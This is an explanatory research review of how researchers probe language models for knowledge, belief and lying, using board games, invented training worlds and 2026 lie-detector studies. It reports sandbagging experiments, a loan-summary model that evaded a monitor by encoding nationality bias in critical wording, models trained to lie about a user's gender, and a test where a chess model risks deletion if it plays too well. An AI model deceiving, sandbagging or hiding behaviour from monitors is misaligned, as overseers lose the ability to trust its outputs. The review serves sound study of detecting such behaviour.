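A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Following the Othello results, Karvonen trained separate linear probes for White's and Black's moves. The probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights.

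He also edited the model's internal board by finding a piece that the model was about to move and subtracting that piece's direction from the activations. On a board without that piece, only 41% of the unedited model's moves were legal, because many of them moved the missing piece. After the edit, the figure was 92% for the larger model. The remaining failures may be due to the imprecise method, since removing one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct.

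### Known boards as a test of other methods

Linear probes need labels, and for most of what a language model represents, nobody has a full list of labels to try. Dictionary learning is a way to search for meaningful directions without them. Its most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of them:

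x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is fixed, and most of the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. They can't easily tell how many features the method has missed in natural language, but in a board game they can list the facts it ought to find, such as "there is a knight on F3".

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on each of the two games and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. To measure coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each fact about the board and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features that indicated some fact about the board with at least 95% precision, then used those features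 together to rebuild the boards of another 1,000 games.

| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The best autoencoders recovered most of the board, but usually not with one feature per fact. They also missed information that linear probes could read from the same activations. So if someone searches a language model for a feature that signals deception and finds none, the model may still have that information.

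Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the older, standard measures of how well an autoencoder preserves the model's predictions and how few features it uses at a time. But researchers chose the list of facts used for scoring, so a feature for something they had not thought of would not raise the score.

### Estimating how strong the players are

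Estimating a player's skill helps a model predict human chess moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves. Lichess records each player's Elo rating, which is higher for stronger players, but Karvonen's models were given only the moves. He trained linear probes on the models' activations from the middle of the game to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model and 88.6% for the 8-layer one. Probes on random networks were right about 70% of the time, so some of the difference can be detected from the moves without much processing.

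To test whether the models used this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added the resulting skill vector to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while they played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting. The games began normally in one condition and with 20 random moves in the other.

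| Model and opening | Score, no change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, ordinary opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, ordinary opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector raised the larger model's score 2.6-fold after random openings. Subtracting it made the models play much worse, although over 98% of their moves remained legal. The improvement is more informative, because many kinds of interference would make a model play worse, but a random disturbance is unlikely to make it play better.

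According to Karvonen, 20 random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model predicts more weak play. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. If so, adding the vector would correct the model's estimate of the players' skill. It didn't restore the model's full strength, perhaps because positions after random moves are also unfamiliar. In ordinary games there was less to correct, and Karvonen notes that the average player in the training data was already stronger than the models.

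### Weak play and withheld knowledge

The 16-layer model scores 17% after a random opening, though it can score 43% with the same weights. Anyone who saw only the lower-scoring games would underestimate it. Researchers worry that more capable systems might deliberately perform badly in a test to seem harmless, which is known as sandbagging.

The chess model's task, however, is to predict the next move in a record. If the players seem weak, a weak move is the best prediction, and a model that always predicted the strongest move would have a higher loss. The model is therefore not withholding its ability when it predicts a weak move, just as Ravfogel and colleagues' model was not lying when it predicted that a text that was wrong about Anya would also be wrong about Carl.

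The model also may not have a better move to withhold. It might compute a strong move and then not output it, or its low estimate of skill might prevent it from computing the strong move at all. Karvonen's win rates are consistent with both explanations.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves. Unlike Karvonen's models, it receives the board and the players' ratings directly. Jiao and colleagues selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They then trained linear probes for 172 facts about the position, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

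That alone is weak evidence of hidden chess knowledge, because these are all facts about the current board, which the model receives as input. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. In test positions with the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. The activations for a weak player thus contained most of the information a linear layer needed to choose well.

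Maia-2 seems to leave some information unused when it imitates a weak player. Jiao and colleagues say this doesn't show that Maia-2 deliberately conceals information or that language models work the same way. The designers trained Maia-2 to reproduce human mistakes and gave it a rating that indicates which mistakes to expect. A model can leave information unused for many reasons. To be sandbagging, it would also have to play badly because of what someone will conclude from its play.

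Experimenters could look for that by varying what an observer seems to believe, but a list of moves contains no observer and no assertions. The move Nf3 may be illegal or foolish, but it can't be false, because it isn't a claim. Board games therefore provide an exact answer for checking whether a method reads a model's internal state correctly, but they can't show whether the method detects lies. To test that, an experimenter would have to add a player who can't see the board, and text in which somebody describes the position to that player.

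## What a complete record of the training text shows about belief and lying

None of the six kinds of invented world described so far contains a speaker who knows the truth and tells someone else a falsehood. The worlds differ in what researchers can list, what counts as true, and where the false statements come from.

| World | What researchers can list | What counts as true | Where falsehoods come from | Is anything a lie? |
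|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Every attribute, its wording and its exposures | The value the program drew | The model, when it can't retrieve a fact or never learned it | No, the text has no liar to imitate |
| Arithmetic by agents | Each equation, its agent and the rule applied | The meaning the researchers call true | Agents who apply a false rule | No, the agents are sincere |
| Four-token sequences | Each pair and the hidden bit | The attribute assigned to each subject | Random draws by the program | No, nobody is speaking |
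| Mathematical problems | Both solutions and all possible errors | The result that algebra software confirms | Slips and false rules that the program inserts | No, the solutions have no authors |
| Knowledge graphs | The true graph and each expert's copy | The true graph | Experts with false beliefs | No, the experts are sincere |
| Board games | Each move and the resulting position | The position under the rules | Only the model, as illegal moves | No, a move asserts nothing |

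The word "sincere" in the table depends on a description that isn't in the training text. Joshi and colleagues describe their untruthful agents as having false beliefs about the operators, but the program would have generated the same equations if they had described the agents as liars who know the true meanings. Likewise, an expert whose graph lists Chicago as Anya Briar Forger's birthplace would write the same text whether we called the expert mistaken or lying. A model can't learn from these corpora to tell liars from people who are honestly mistaken, because the two write the same text.

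### What researchers can settle from the record

With a complete record, researchers can be certain that a model never saw some fact. Suppose Anya was born in Princeton, but the training text never says so and nothing else in her world implies it. If the model answers "Chicago", it can't be hiding her real birthplace, because it had no way to learn it. Researchers can rarely be this sure about a real person and a model trained on the web. They still need to search the record for stray mentions. For *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Artem Suslov left the biographies of 1,000 invented people out of the fine-tuning text, but some of their names and details could still appear there in false claims that the model learned to reject.

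Researchers who know the exact frequencies in the training text can compare a model's preferences with them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, the correct solution's share of the probability fell from 56.3% to 36.1% as the number of random false solutions per problem rose from one to four. Matching the frequencies would have lowered the share from 50% to 20%, so the preference for the correct solution did not shrink. Without the frequencies, the drop could be mistaken for a growing preference for errors.

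Researchers also know whether each statement has an author and, if so, who it is. Ravfogel and colleagues describe truth in their model as a hidden variable that the model infers. They can rule out simpler cues because the program that generates their training text doesn't mark false sequences with any particular word, name or style.

The greatest advantage of a small world may be that researchers can change one fact and train the model again, which took half an hour at most for Ravfogel and colleagues' main model. Suppose the training text says Anya was born in Princeton, but the model tells some hearers she comes from Chicago. Researchers could change her birthplace to Chicago throughout the text and retrain. If the model had been avoiding the truth, it should now avoid Chicago, but if it had answered "Chicago" only because many people come from there, it should keep giving that answer.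 They would need to repeat this from several random starting points, because retraining alone can change an answer. The experiments described so far made broader changes, such as altering which agents are truthful or how the program picks every false solution.

### What the record leaves open

The record can't show whether a model learned a fact it was shown. Suslov labels whether the model saw a fact separately from whether it reliably answers questions about it, and tries to predict both labels. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with 600 million parameters, on 155,844 questions and answers about the birth years, addresses and housemates of another 1,000 invented people. After five passes through this data, the model correctly answered all 384 questions in a sample from it.

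He then trained two small classifiers on the model's activations. An exposure classifier received the activations at the end of a question and judged whether the fine-tuning text had included the people in question, left them out, or included only one of two. A response classifier also received the activations at the end of the model's reply, and sorted replies into "reliable", "questionable" and "no training evidence". Across four versions of the experiment, the exposure classifier was right 67.1% to 68.6% of the time and the response classifier 73.9% to 75.3%. In two of those versions, the exposure classifier also had access to the model's weights. A classifier that used only the words of the question and reply was right 54.7% of the time.

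These scores don't show that exposure is harder to detect than reliability, because the two labels hardly differed. Suslov counted a reply as reliable if it concerned people in the fine-tuning text and matched the correct answer. A control classifier that apparently labelled everything "reliable" was right on 798 of the 800 questions about such people, so the model must have answered all but two of them correctly. Every question about people missing from the text counted as "no training evidence", and every mixed question as "questionable". The exposure and response labels therefore corresponded in 1,998 of 2,000 cases, and the response classifier probably did better because it had more information. Suslov also used a single random seed and picked the best scores after seeing the test results.

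To separate the labels properly, an experimenter would need facts that a model had seen but only partly learned. In one run by Zucchet and colleagues, for example, about eleven exposures per person left half the attributes unlearned. The experimenter would also need to track lucky guesses. Almost two-thirds of Suslov's test questions were yes-or-no, and a model can often answer these correctly about people it has never encountered, but his labels put right and wrong answers about such people in the same class.

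The record is no better as evidence that a model misleads on purpose. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will conclude. They also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. Although its developers knew exactly what they had rewarded, it is still unclear whether the model was concealing something, like the poker player, or had picked up a habit, like the opossum.

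### Four criteria for belief and one birthplace

Researchers also need a criterion for belief before they can call a false statement a lie. They use several criteria, which can lead to different conclusions about whether a model believes that Anya was born in Princeton.

The simplest criterion treats a model's most probable answer as its belief. Abreu and colleagues' model was trained on 100 experts who each know a fifth of the facts. In the example worked out earlier, it gives Princeton a probability of 20% and each wrong city only 1.6%, so by this criterion it would believe the answer is Princeton.

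A stricter criterion asks for consistency. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for whom a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things that agree with it, when asked directly. Ren and colleagues add that nobody should be pressuring the model to lie. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn consistency into a test of prediction. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases, for instance about whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions ask for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, they write

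logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), αⱼ sets how readily the question gets a yes, and βⱼ sets how sharply the answer depends on z. They infer z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models fitted much worse, so a small model trained on an invented world might well fail this test.

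A model's beliefs should also affect its choices. In a 2023 post, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues infer what they call revealed beliefs from choices such as whether a model suggests a banana or an apple to someone who needs potassium. For Anya, one could ask the model whether she should buy a ticket to New Jersey or Illinois to visit her birthplace. But a model's choices aren't always consistent. The post describes a version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to give wrong answers about fruit, that answered that bananas are green. It suggested that a girl who loves yellow should paint an apple, but that an artist who wanted a splash of yellow should use a banana.

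Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Its internal states, however, are completely open to inspection. Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to determine its output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, similarly define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing the state that encodes Princeton to one that encodes Denver, which should change both the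 birthplace and the ticket.

Accuracy is an awkward requirement for models trained on invented worlds. Suppose Anya was born elsewhere, but 80 of 100 experts write that she was born in Chicago. A model that concludes she was born in Chicago is being reasonable given its text, but it is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness because nobody can say what a model ought to conclude from most of the internet. They suggest in a footnote that reasonableness may suit models trained on synthetic data better, and a complete record of the training text makes it possible to judge whether a conclusion is reasonable.

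Three models from earlier sections show how far the criteria diverge. The entries extend results for other attributes to birthplaces where necessary.

| Criterion | One biography, fixed order | 100 experts, each 20% right | Five reworded, shuffled biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer is Princeton | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Answers are consistent | No | Yes with greedy decoding, no at temperature 1 | Yes |
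| Model uses the fact in inference | Presumably no | Not tested | Poorly, unless it writes the fact out first |
| Internal state drives behaviour | Perhaps, but only after the rest of the biography | Not tested | Probably, but nobody altered the state |

A program can also meet all the behavioural criteria and fail an internal one. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that looks up a stored reply to every question. It could be perfectly consistent about Princeton and always recommend the right ticket without any state that represents Anya's birthplace. Even when a relevant internal state exists, it may be hard to say what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. In a world made only of text, a state that encodes where Anya was born is very hard to distinguish from one that encodes which city usually follows her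 name.

Consistency in a neutral setting seems the best starting criterion for a test of lying, because it identifies facts that the model could have stated. Inference is a useful extra check, but requiring it would be too demanding, since a model can know Princeton and still be bad at geography. Evidence from inside the model becomes essential if the model might maintain a lie in every setting. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results, which include hypothetical bets, have weakened that doubt for the most capable models, but not for small ones.

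### Whether an imitator can lie

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a system built on a language model can't literally lie. A person who says something false may believe it, may intend to deceive, or may just be making things up. The paper argues that only the last applies literally to such a system, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own and is playing a role "all the way down". This argument fits a small model trained from scratch even better than the chatbots the paper discusses. If a liar in a passage would say "Chicago" next, then "Chicago" is a good prediction, and the training doesn't depend on whether anyone is fooled.

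Herrmann and Levinstein reject a common version of this argument, that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. The training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in the process. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text, and it has to do so to imitate a well-informed liar. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) counts a model as dishonest if its accuracy on true-or-false questions is far below chance, because scoring that low requires working out whether a statement is true and then giving the opposite answer.

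A false answer is not enough to show that a model intends to deceive. Hofstätter and colleagues class a model as lying if it contradicts a passage it has been given and, when the passage is changed, changes its answer to contradict the new version. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered that apples have a lot of potassium when told they have little, and that apples are a poor source when told they have a lot. This is good evidence that the model used the passage, but a fixed habit of inverting answers about fruit would produce the same replies. Hofstätter and colleagues describe their argument that the model acts intentionally as informal.

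One could try to define deception without beliefs or intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and if a hearer who believed it and acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. A small imitative model could produce such an output, and so could Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model, which saw each fact hundreds of times and still can't answer questions about most of them. If a wrong answer happened to help it carry out its instructions, its failure to retrieve the right one would count as deception.

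None of the models trained on the six worlds lies, if lying requires an intention to mislead. A model trained on text by liars who adapt to their hearers would be a harder case. Shanahan and colleagues would presumably say that the model only plays a character who lies, though they concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects. Smolin and Wilder similarly ask whether a belief belongs to the model, to a single conversation, or to a persona. Researchers can test a lie detector without settling who is responsible for the false statements, as long as those statements depend on both the truth and what the hearer knows.

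### Four speakers in one world

The following illustrative design would produce such statements. Nobody has reported running it, and its numbers are for a model that imitates every speaker perfectly.

The world contains several thousand people, each born in one of 200 cities. A model trains from scratch on reference entries, which give every person's birthplace in several wordings, and on conversations that name the speaker and describe what the hearer knows. There are four speakers:

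- An honest speaker has read the entries and tells everyone the truth.
- A liar has read the entries too. He tells the truth to hearers who already know it, since they would catch him out, and names a wrong city to everyone else.
- A guesser has read nothing and picks a city at random.
- A storyteller has read the entries but announces that she is telling a tale, and in the tale she always names a wrong city.

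The researchers set aside 1,000 people, including Anya, who appear in the entries but in none of the conversations, so the model can't have memorized what the liar says about them. After training, the researchers ask for each person's birthplace in several wordings, in a neutral context with no speaker or hearer. Suppose the model gives the right city in every wording for 920 people. Only those 920 facts can be used in the test, because the model might answer falsely about the other 80 out of ignorance.

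This selection requires open-ended questions. If the model knew nothing about the other 80 people and had to choose between two cities for each, it would get about 40 right by luck. With 200 cities to choose from, it would probably get none right.

For the test itself, a choice between two cities works better. When the question is open, the guesser names the right city for about 5 of the 920 people and the liar for none, so the two look almost the same. The researchers therefore have a hearer ask each speaker something like "Was Anya born in Princeton or Chicago?", where one of the two cities is correct. The training conversations need to include questions of this form. A perfect imitator would then give these numbers of correct answers:

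| Speaker | Hearer doesn't know the birthplace | Hearer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker | 920 | 920 |
| Liar | 0 | 920 |
| Guesser | about 460 | about 460 |
| Storyteller, in a tale | 0 | 0 |

Counting falsehoods would not isolate the liar. When the hearer doesn't know the answer, the model produces 920 falsehoods as the liar, 920 as the storyteller and about 460 as the guesser. Comparing each answer with what the model has learned doesn't help, because the model has learned all 920 birthplaces, even when it writes lines for the guesser, who doesn't know them. A detector that flags every mismatch between what a model has learned and what it writes would flag honest but wrong guesses and fairy tales as well as lies.

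The liar's accuracy distinguishes it from the guesser. Chance would make the guesser's score vary by about 15 either way, so a score of 0 can't be bad luck. It shows that the model used the true answer to avoid giving it. The storyteller also scores 0, but when the hearer already knows the birthplace, the liar's score rises to 920 while the storyteller's stays at 0.

The researchers can rule out that a detector has only learned to recognize the liar by comparing his answers to the two kinds of hearer. A detector that only recognizes him would flag all 1,840 answers, although half are true. The best single measure is therefore how much a speaker's accuracy changes with what the hearer knows, which is 920 for the liar and about zero for everyone else.

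Shanahan and colleagues suggest similar comparisons. They expect made-up answers to vary when the model regenerates its reply, and deliberate falsehoods to vary less. That test alone would fail here if the liar named a different wrong city each time. They also describe a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and one who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to them about different things, so someone who plays both buyers can expose him. The liar here can be exposed in the same way, because what he says depends on who is listening.

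The model could still be following a simple rule, such as naming the wrong city whenever the liar's name appears with the words "does not know". To test for this, the researchers can describe the hearer's knowledge in ways that never occurred in the training conversations, such as mentioning that the hearer grew up next door to Anya. They can also introduce a new speaker who lies in a few conversations and see whether the model extends the pattern to him. If the model's false statements still depend on what the hearer could be expected to know, it is probably not just reacting to particular words. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a small model might not understand the new descriptions.

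Finally, the researchers can change Anya's birthplace to Chicago in the reference entries and retrain. When a hearer who doesn't know asks whether she was born in Princeton or Chicago, the liar's answer should switch from Chicago to Princeton. The storyteller's should switch too, and the guesser's should stay evenly divided. If the liar still answered "Chicago", something other than Anya's recorded birthplace, such as how common each city is in the text, would be determining the answer.

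## How far the results carry over to pretrained models

Even if researchers build the world with four speakers and a detector flags the liar's false answers but not the guesser's or the storyteller's, they still won't know whether the detector works on the much larger models that people use.

A result from a small model can carry over to a pretrained model in three ways. The pretrained model may show the same behaviour, such as failing to state a fact that its weights contain. Similar processes inside the two networks may also produce that behaviour. Finally, the same numbers may hold, such as two bits of storage per parameter. Similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism, because different processes can produce the same output. A similar mechanism, in turn, gives little reason to expect the same numbers.

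Some lessons apply to pretrained models if they behave like the small ones, even if the mechanism differs. For example, anyone who tests a large model for lying should check that it can retrieve the fact in question, regardless of why retrieval might fail. Results from probes that read activations carry over only if the mechanism does too, because two models might both lie while representing the truth in different ways.

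Researchers have tested some of the earlier findings in pretrained models, but rarely in all three respects.

| Finding in small models | Same behaviour in pretrained models? | Same mechanism? | Same numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question can't retrieve some stored facts | Yes, in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | Partly tested | Not tested |
| Answers follow a truthful or untruthful persona | Partly, in Alpaca | Not tested | Not tested |
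| Confidence drops after a false statement | Yes, in Llama 3 8B | Apparently different in Pythia-6.9B | No, the truth signal came without the long delay |
| Models favour correct solutions over random errors | Not tested | Not tested | Doubtful, since the figures vary with size and design |
| The most common answer beats every expert | Yes, after fine-tuning on invented text | Not tested | Not tested |
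| Researchers can edit an internal board | Not tested outside games | Not tested | Not tested |

The case that small and pretrained models share a mechanism is strongest for retrieval. Zucchet and colleagues chose their version of the biographies partly to get a small model that works like a large one. Earlier research they cite found that pretrained models encode information about a person as soon as the name appears, as small models do after training on reordered biographies. This resemblance doesn't show that GPT-5 fails to retrieve facts because it linked them to the wrong cues.

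Results can change with model size even among small models. In the experiments on mathematical problems, an apparent preference for false solutions at 3.5 million parameters had become a preference for correct ones at 86 million. Results also depend on the rest of the training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Changing the mix can abruptly change how much knowledge a model acquires. A hundred exposures to a fact may therefore have very different effects in different corpora.

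### Larger models with partly known training text

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise between an invented world and the open web. In *LittleLearner*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters from scratch on 88 billion tokens of web text at the level of US elementary school, up to fifth grade. They started with a large collection of educational web pages and discarded any page where more than 5% of the words are typically learned after age 12. Classifiers then removed pages that seemed too advanced, and further filters caught algebraic notation and terms typical of higher grades. For each model, they trained a control of the same design and size on unfiltered text.

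The filters remove most advanced material, but not all of it. On a separate collection with known grade levels, they let through 2.48% of 6,000 passages from above fifth grade, although only three of these contained ideas that were really too advanced. In the finished corpus, 0.09% of passages matched one of 126 phrases from the higher-grade curriculum. The corpus is so large that this comes to about 79,000 passages, if a passage averages 1,000 tokens.

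When asked what gravity is, the largest filtered model answered that it is the force that pulls everything down. It described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces", while the control correctly described a thought experiment in quantum mechanics. The answer about the cat is false, but there is good reason to call it an error rather than a lie, because the filtering left the model little or no chance to learn the right answer.

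On mathematics, the gap between the filtered model and its control widened with each grade. Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many as the control. Li and colleagues tried a larger model, worked examples in the prompt, and further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each helped somewhat on problems within the curriculum, but little or not at all on problems far beyond it. Reinforcement learning on unfiltered questions helped the control considerably more.

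This could be useful for research on sandbagging. Researchers who try to draw out a model's hidden abilities can rarely tell whether they have revealed an ability or taught it. If their technique produced eighth-grade algebra in the filtered model, they would have good reason to think it had taught the algebra.

However, the filter controls which topics the model sees, not which individual statements. Nobody can list which facts about planets the model saw, how often it saw them, or which pages got them wrong. We also can't assume that it saw a particular elementary fact, because the filters rejected about 65% of suitable passages in one test. The corpus is therefore better evidence of what the model doesn't know than of what it does.

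*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from a known list of sources, mainly 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote roughly a hundred questions for each passage, and another, given the passage, wrote reasoning and answers. The researchers then trained models of 56 million to 13 billion parameters only on SYNTH.

When asked about 500 subjects from the list and 600 whose articles were not on it, the largest model declined to answer for about 20% of the listed subjects and 67% of the others. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims about listed subjects were right, compared with 62% for the others. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined for only 7% of the unlisted subjects and was 81% accurate on the rest, presumably because its training data covered many of them.

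The 62% is a reason not to treat the list of articles as a complete list of the facts in the corpus. Some of the correct claims may be generic, and some may come from listed articles that mention the unlisted subject. The models that wrote the corpus were also trained on far more than Wikipedia, and may have added facts from other sources. If a SYNTH model gives a wrong answer about an unlisted subject, we can't rule out from the list alone that it had learned the right one.

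The high rate of declined answers also suggests a possible reason why Zucchet and colleagues' models confidently gave birthplaces for people they had not seen in training. A fifth of the questions in SYNTH call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, whereas those models' training text had no such examples. This lack of examples may partly explain the invented birthplaces, but measuring how much would require training a model on SYNTH without the refusals.

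The paper also concludes that predictions about capacity from controlled experiments "transfer cleanly" to general-purpose models. But its tests measure accuracy and abstention, and don't establish that these models store two bits per parameter.

In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the natural text used to train a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is public, without altering it. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they looked for documents containing both the question's keywords and its answer, and had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether any of up to 100 of them was sufficient to answer it. If none was, Llama checked the ten documents closest to the question in meaning. A question counted as "answerable" if at least one document was sufficient. The test set contains 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones.

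An earlier method had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model always answered it correctly. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions this method ruled out were answerable from the training text. When prompted, Pythia gave an exact correct answer to only 31% of the answerable questions. So this 12-billion-parameter model, like those trained on the biographies, had been exposed to facts that it could not reliably give when asked. The paper therefore goes too far in stating that access to the training data reveals exactly what the model knows, since the data shows only what the model had a chance to learn.

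The labels are also less certain than a generating program's records. The judge agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time. Even small error rates add up over many documents. If a judge wrongly approved 2% of unsuitable documents, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of it approving at least one of 100 unsuitable documents would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Pythia's output probabilities hardly differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, whereas the models trained on biographies were on average less confident about people who weren't in their training data. These results needn't conflict, because Pythia evidently failed to learn many of the answers in its training text, which would make any difference harder to detect.

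Researchers can also plant invented facts in natural text. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers did this at scale. They divided a set of synthetic documents into four groups, left one out of the training text, and repeated the others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides invented facts for similar experiments, in documents that imitate ordinary web pages. Planting facts this way seems the most promising compromise for studying lies, because the model can be capable enough to hold a conversation and researchers still know the history of the planted facts.

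| Training text | Can researchers show that a fact is missing? | Can they count exposures? | Can they list the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented facts in natural text | Yes, for those facts | Yes, for those facts | Only among those facts |
| SYNTH | Not from the list of articles | Only roughly | No |
| LittleLearner | Mostly, for advanced topics | No | No |
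| Pythia's public text | Only as well as search and an AI judge allow | Only roughly | No |

### Lie detectors on pretrained models

Three studies from 2026 tested lie detectors on pretrained models. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked 31 open models trivia questions under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model was tested only on questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

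The researchers also built 13 models that lie because of their training. Some act as if the user is a woman but deny having information about the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one used the feminine "allée". To check that the models really held this belief, the researchers used only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also gave the models new tasks where the user's gender mattered indirectly. Models built on one base model relied on the trained belief in 60% of these cases, and those built on its successor did so in 78%. This is better evidence of a real belief than there was for earlier models trained to lie.

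The study compared four detectors. An instruction probe is trained on activations from statements made under honest and dishonest instructions. A follow-up probe reads the activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?" The third detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a separate model that reads the conversation and the written reasoning.

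For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers at Anthropic and collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model will be deleted if its rating rises too high. In another, the prompt stars a wrong answer, and the model picks that answer but doesn't mention the star when explaining its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to judge whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

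von Klinski and colleagues studied role-play. They asked three models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. The resulting 8,916 responses include a true and a false answer to each question. In the easier test, only the false answers follow a description of the character, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the description. In the harder test, the researchers placed both answers after the same description.

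In the table below, an AUROC well under 0.5 means a detector tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The role-play scores are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Study | Detector | Easier test (AUROC) | Harder test (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Instruction probe | 0.91, prompted lies | 0.75, trained liars |
| Cooney and colleagues | Follow-up probe | 0.87, prompted lies | 0.75, trained liars |
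| Cooney and colleagues | Unrelated questions | 0.93, prompted lies | 0.62, trained liars |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.95, familiar lie types | 0.70–0.75, new lie types |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Instruction probe | 0.86, different descriptions | 0.44, same description |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Follow-up probe | 0.90, different descriptions | 0.33, same description |
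| von Klinski and colleagues | Their new probe | 0.98, different descriptions | 0.98, same description |

Most of the detectors did much worse on the harder test, and some did even worse in practice than these scores suggest. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. At that threshold, the instruction probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The probe still ranked most of the trained models' lies above their honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated the two well.

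The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the instruction probe scored close to chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the training. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but only 0.65 on the trained liars, so the training probably caused the drop.

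The model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favours it because the researchers included only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

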